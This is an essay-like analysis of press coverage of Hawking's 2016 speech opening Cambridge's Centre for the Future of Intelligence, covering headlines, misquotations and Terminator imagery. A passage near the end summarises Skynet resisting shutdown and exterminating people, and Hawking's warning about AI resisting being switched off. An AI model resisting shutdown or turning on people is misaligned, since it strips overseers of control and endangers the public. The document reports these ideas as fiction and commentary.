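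Boden objected to robots that pose as companions and hold emotional conversations, which she called a betrayal of human dignity, but not to robots that play music. When people replied that the person might otherwise be alone, she said that being alone was terrible too, but no worse. Researchers could test part of her view by giving some old people a robot in addition to their usual visits and others a robot in place of some visits, then comparing their loneliness and health after a year. They should also count how often families came, because a robot that cheers someone up may give relatives an excuse to stay away. If the people with robots were happier and had just as many visitors, the practical case against robot companions would be weak, though Boden could still say that those people deserved someone who cared.

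## How the press reported the launch

The University of Cambridge published the best-known sentence of Hawking's speech the day before he gave it. A notice dated 18 October quoted it in the second paragraph, above the details of the centre's funding and research topics. On the night of the launch, the university took the headline of its press release from the same sentence. The release opened with AI's power to end poverty and disease or "hasten the end of human civilisation", and included the whole speech at the bottom, so a reporter could have written the story without attending.

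The university's release quoted Hawking on the dangers of AI first, although in his speech he had described the benefits first. It left out his remark about an AI with a will of its own, which is in the transcript, and misquoted him as mentioning "a computer game winning at the game of Go". *Artificial intelligence research crucial to the human race*, in the London business paper City AM, printed several of the release's quotations in the same order, as one continuous statement. Its readers therefore saw Hawking move from weapons and oppression to hope, the reverse of what the audience heard.

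### What each outlet led with

The reports that a search finds ten years later show how differently editors treated the same material. They are not a representative sample, so they don't show how common each treatment was.

Some outlets led with both halves of Hawking's sentence. Alex Hern's report in The Guardian was headlined *Stephen Hawking: AI will be 'either best or worst thing' for humanity*. The BBC's headline asked whether AI would "kill or save humankind", and TechRadar, a technology site, adapted Dickens's line about the best of times and the worst of times. The Long and Short opened with the whole sentence, but its headline used a more neutral line from the speech about AI transforming every aspect of our lives.

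Others led with the "worst" half alone. The men's magazine ShortList ran the headline *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen to humanity* and added the advice "Run for the hills". The New Zealand Herald opened by attributing to Hawking the claim that AI could be "the biggest disaster in humanity's history", though he never used the word "disaster". Both outlets printed his full sentence further down. A report by the Press Trust of India, a news agency, as printed in the Indian daily The Tribune, quoted only "the worst thing ever to happen to humanity", though it also mentioned the benefits. The news site Rediff ran the same text under a harsher headline, *Artificial intelligence may be humanity's greatest disaster* (2016).

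A third group led with the centre. AFP's reporter, Guihaire, opened with the new institution and left out the best-or-worst sentence, but quoted Hawking on both benefits and dangers. Business Insider took its headline from his praise of the centre's research. City AM treated the opening as a boost to Britain's standing in AI. It also reported that MPs had called for a government strategy on AI the week before, and that Google's DeepMind, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had just formed the Partnership on AI, which had similar aims. This context was more useful than another warning to readers wondering why such a centre was opening in 2016.

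The BBC alone labelled the speech in three different ways. It headlined its article with the question of whether AI would kill or save us, and captioned the video inside it "AI could be the worst thing for humanity". It titled a separate video page *Stephen Hawking warns of dangerous AI* and quoted the full, two-sided sentence directly below. The alarming versions seem to have come mostly from headline and caption writers, since the articles themselves were usually fairer.

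There was also less independent reporting than the number of articles suggests, because much of the worldwide coverage came from one press release and one journalist. Business Insider, the Press Trust of India and the British technology site Silicon UK (in *AI Is 'Either The Best Or The Worst Thing' For Humanity*) all credited The Guardian for quotations. All three also made the same small slip in quoting Hawking, dropping the second "of" from his remark that the research was crucial to the future "of our civilisation and of our species".

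### What reporters lost or changed

The most serious change was to Boden's warning. She had said that AI "has limitations, which present grave dangers given uncritical use". Guihaire wrote that the technology, if misused, "presents grave dangers", which attributes the danger to AI itself rather than to its limitations. Misuse also suggests bad intentions, whereas Boden was worried about well-meaning people who trust a machine too much. Laws against misuse would not help a hospital that bought a robot carer in good faith.

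The New Zealand Herald and TechRadar both dropped "yet" from Hawking's next sentence, "We do not yet know which". The word means that the ignorance is temporary, which was his reason for wanting a research centre. Without it, he seems resigned to not knowing.

Other mistakes did less harm. Engadget said that the centre opened on a Monday and that CFI was part of CSER. The BBC once called CFI the "Centre for the Study of Intelligence" and said Hawking predicted "the conquest of climate change", when he had hoped only to undo some of the damage industrialisation did to nature. City AM changed "no deep difference" between brains and computers to "little difference". ShortList wrote that Hawking had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons a few months earlier, but he had signed it in July 2015, fifteen months before the launch.

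### Whether Hawking had mellowed

Several outlets suggested Hawking had changed his mind. Silicon UK wrote that he "seems to have mellowed", because he now saw potential in AI as well as pitfalls. VICE News' *Even Stephen Hawking is unsure about what AI means for us* said he had been very sceptical of AI's benefits and now admitted that he did not know how things would turn out. TechRadar said he had "sat on the proverbial fence".

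His earlier statements do not support this. The 2014 article had already raised the hope of ending war, disease and poverty. In January 2015 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called AI's potential benefits "huge" and, as Computerworld later quoted it, described eradicating disease and poverty as "not unfathomable". When the University of Cambridge announced the centre's grant that December, it quoted him as expecting human-level AI to bring one extreme or the other, "so there's huge value in getting it right".

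The reporters were probably comparing the speech with Hawking's BBC interview of December 2014, in which he said that full AI could end the human race. That was his gloomiest statement, and the launch speech does sound hopeful by comparison. But even then, as Dazed reported at the time, he called existing AI "very useful". "On the fence" is also a strange description, because although Hawking was undecided about whether AI would turn out well, he had just ruled out every moderate outcome.

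### The Terminator complaint

Rory Cellan-Jones, who covered the launch for the BBC, thought the centre's practical questions were more urgent than "the threat from some future Terminator". Long before robots decide whether they need us, he wrote, people will have to settle whether a driverless car should protect its passengers or pedestrians. He was also struck by Boden's fears about robots caring for old people, and pointed out that governments would be tempted to use them to cut the cost of social care.

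Cellan-Jones was right about the order in which these problems would arrive, but research on the later ones may still need to start early, because a problem that takes 20 years to solve needs attention 20 years before it becomes urgent. He partly accepted this, crediting the "prophets of AI doom" with starting a debate that the world needed and citing the centre's opening as evidence that they had succeeded. Elite American newspapers now mostly share his preference. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied three and found that they emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

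Calum Chace (2016), a writer on AI, welcomed the warnings from Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, which he thought had alerted people to how fast AI was advancing. But he criticized newspapers for filling their pages with pictures of the Terminator during what he called "the Great Robot Freak-Out of 2015". He agreed that the image gets attention, but worried that it makes sensible researchers cringe, so that they play down real risks or, like senior people at Google, stop talking about them. If so, the pictures mostly harm efforts to warn people about AI. Chace offered this as an impression, though, and researchers had other reasons to keep quiet, such as not wanting to alarm their employers' customers.

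Price told Hern that the centre's founders had also been trying to "slay the 'terminator' meme", but they had little success that week. Guihaire promised readers research on "'Terminator' style military droids" in his second paragraph, ShortList joked about Terminator-induced apocalypses, and Cellan-Jones used the name to dismiss the idea. Cambridge had not helped, since the first sentence of its own press release mentioned the end of civilisation.

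The plot of the films is closer to Hawking's argument than the pictures are. Obozintsev (2018) summarises the plot in *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware. When the makers of Skynet, a military computer system, try to switch it off, it treats people as a threat and sets out to exterminate them so that it can carry out its original programming. Hawking had described a similar resistance to being switched off in his Reddit answers. A photograph of a metal skeleton with red eyes shows none of this, and leaves people worrying about robots' bodies when they should be worrying about robots' goals.

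Obozintsev also measured how often such references appear in a random sample of 64 stories about AI from The New York Times, The Washington Post, USA Today and CNN between 2007 and 2017. Only nine of them, or 14 per cent, mentioned a fictional AI, with four mentions of the Terminator films. About a third of the stories presented AI as a science that might run out of control, but most were positive overall. The sample is small and covers only words, while Chace was complaining about pictures.

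The evidence on how often the press illustrated AI stories with robots is mixed. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from six German quality newspapers and magazines. Robots made up 16 per cent of the objects shown in 2019 and 7 per cent in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and people were far more common in both periods. But they also cite an automated study by Zhai and colleagues, which found that robots were the most common type of image in AI news and became more so between 2015 and 2019, a period that includes the launch. Neither Obozintsev nor the German team looked at tabloids or magazines like ShortList, where killer robots were probably most common.

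An experiment in Obozintsev's thesis suggests that newspapers may not be the main source of people's fears about AI. She gave students one of four versions of an article about software that recognises emotions. One stressed the benefits, another the dangers, a third both, and the fourth neither. The 176 students who finished the survey held similar opinions of AI whichever version they read, although those who read about both benefits and dangers reported more positive feelings. When she asked what AI brought to mind, most described a threat to humanity, and some named Skynet or the Terminator. They had evidently formed these associations before reading the article. An experiment with one article cannot measure the effect of years of headlines, but films are probably more to blame for these fears than the reporters who mention them.

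### The sentence after the launch

Hawking kept using the sentence. On 27 April 2017 he gave a video address to a technology conference in Beijing, and the organisers showed it again in Sydney later that year. Computerworld reported that he repeated that powerful AI would be the best thing or the worst, but added that people could not know whether AI would help them infinitely, ignore and sideline them, or conceivably destroy them. Being ignored by machines is neither the best nor the worst outcome, so he had implicitly allowed for a third. Headline writers preferred to focus on destruction. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN published *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017), and ZDNet's *Stephen Hawking issues familiar warning to China against AI* treated the warning as a repeat of earlier ones.

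He used it again at the Web Summit in Lisbon on 6 November 2017, saying that effective AI might prove to be civilisation's biggest event, "Or the worst" (Detrick, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*). He also said again that he was thankful someone had been listening. Lucy Ingham, who covered the talk for *Factor* magazine, thought the headlines about doom had missed how balanced his view was.

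Wording from press reports of the launch reappeared in Hawking's own texts. *GMIC北京2017霍金教授演讲* (Hawking, 2017), a transcript of his Beijing address, describes how CFI grew partly out of the "Centre for Existential Risk" in almost the same words as Hern's article, including the shortened name. The Chinese translation also describes Hawking as the centre's founder, although he only opened it.

His posthumous book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, contains a clearer case. In its chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, the centre is to tackle "open-ended questions raised by the rapid pace of development in AI research". The Tribune had printed the same words in October 2016 as a journalist's description. In the next sentence Hawking describes CFI as "dedicated to researching the future of intelligence as crucial to" civilisation's future, which is hardly grammatical.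 The wording makes sense in the Tribune's version, where Hawking had praised the creation of an institute dedicated to researching the future of intelligence and had called it crucial. Somebody preparing his texts seems to have copied a news story and deleted the part about Hawking praising the centre's creation.

In its sentence about AI being either the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity, the book returned to the more careful wording of Hawking's 2015 Google talk, "super-intelligent AI would be". This made little difference to the coverage. The Washington Times (2018) described the book as a warning from beyond the grave that intelligent machines "will soon rule", although the chapter says only that computers are likely to overtake people within the next hundred years.

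In September 2025 the centre's home page, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, still displayed Hawking's sentence first, followed by statements from Boden, Price and Ghahramani. Its wording, that the centre's research "will be crucial" to the future of our civilisation, comes from the notice of 18 October 2016. In his speech the next day, Hawking said that the research "is" crucial.
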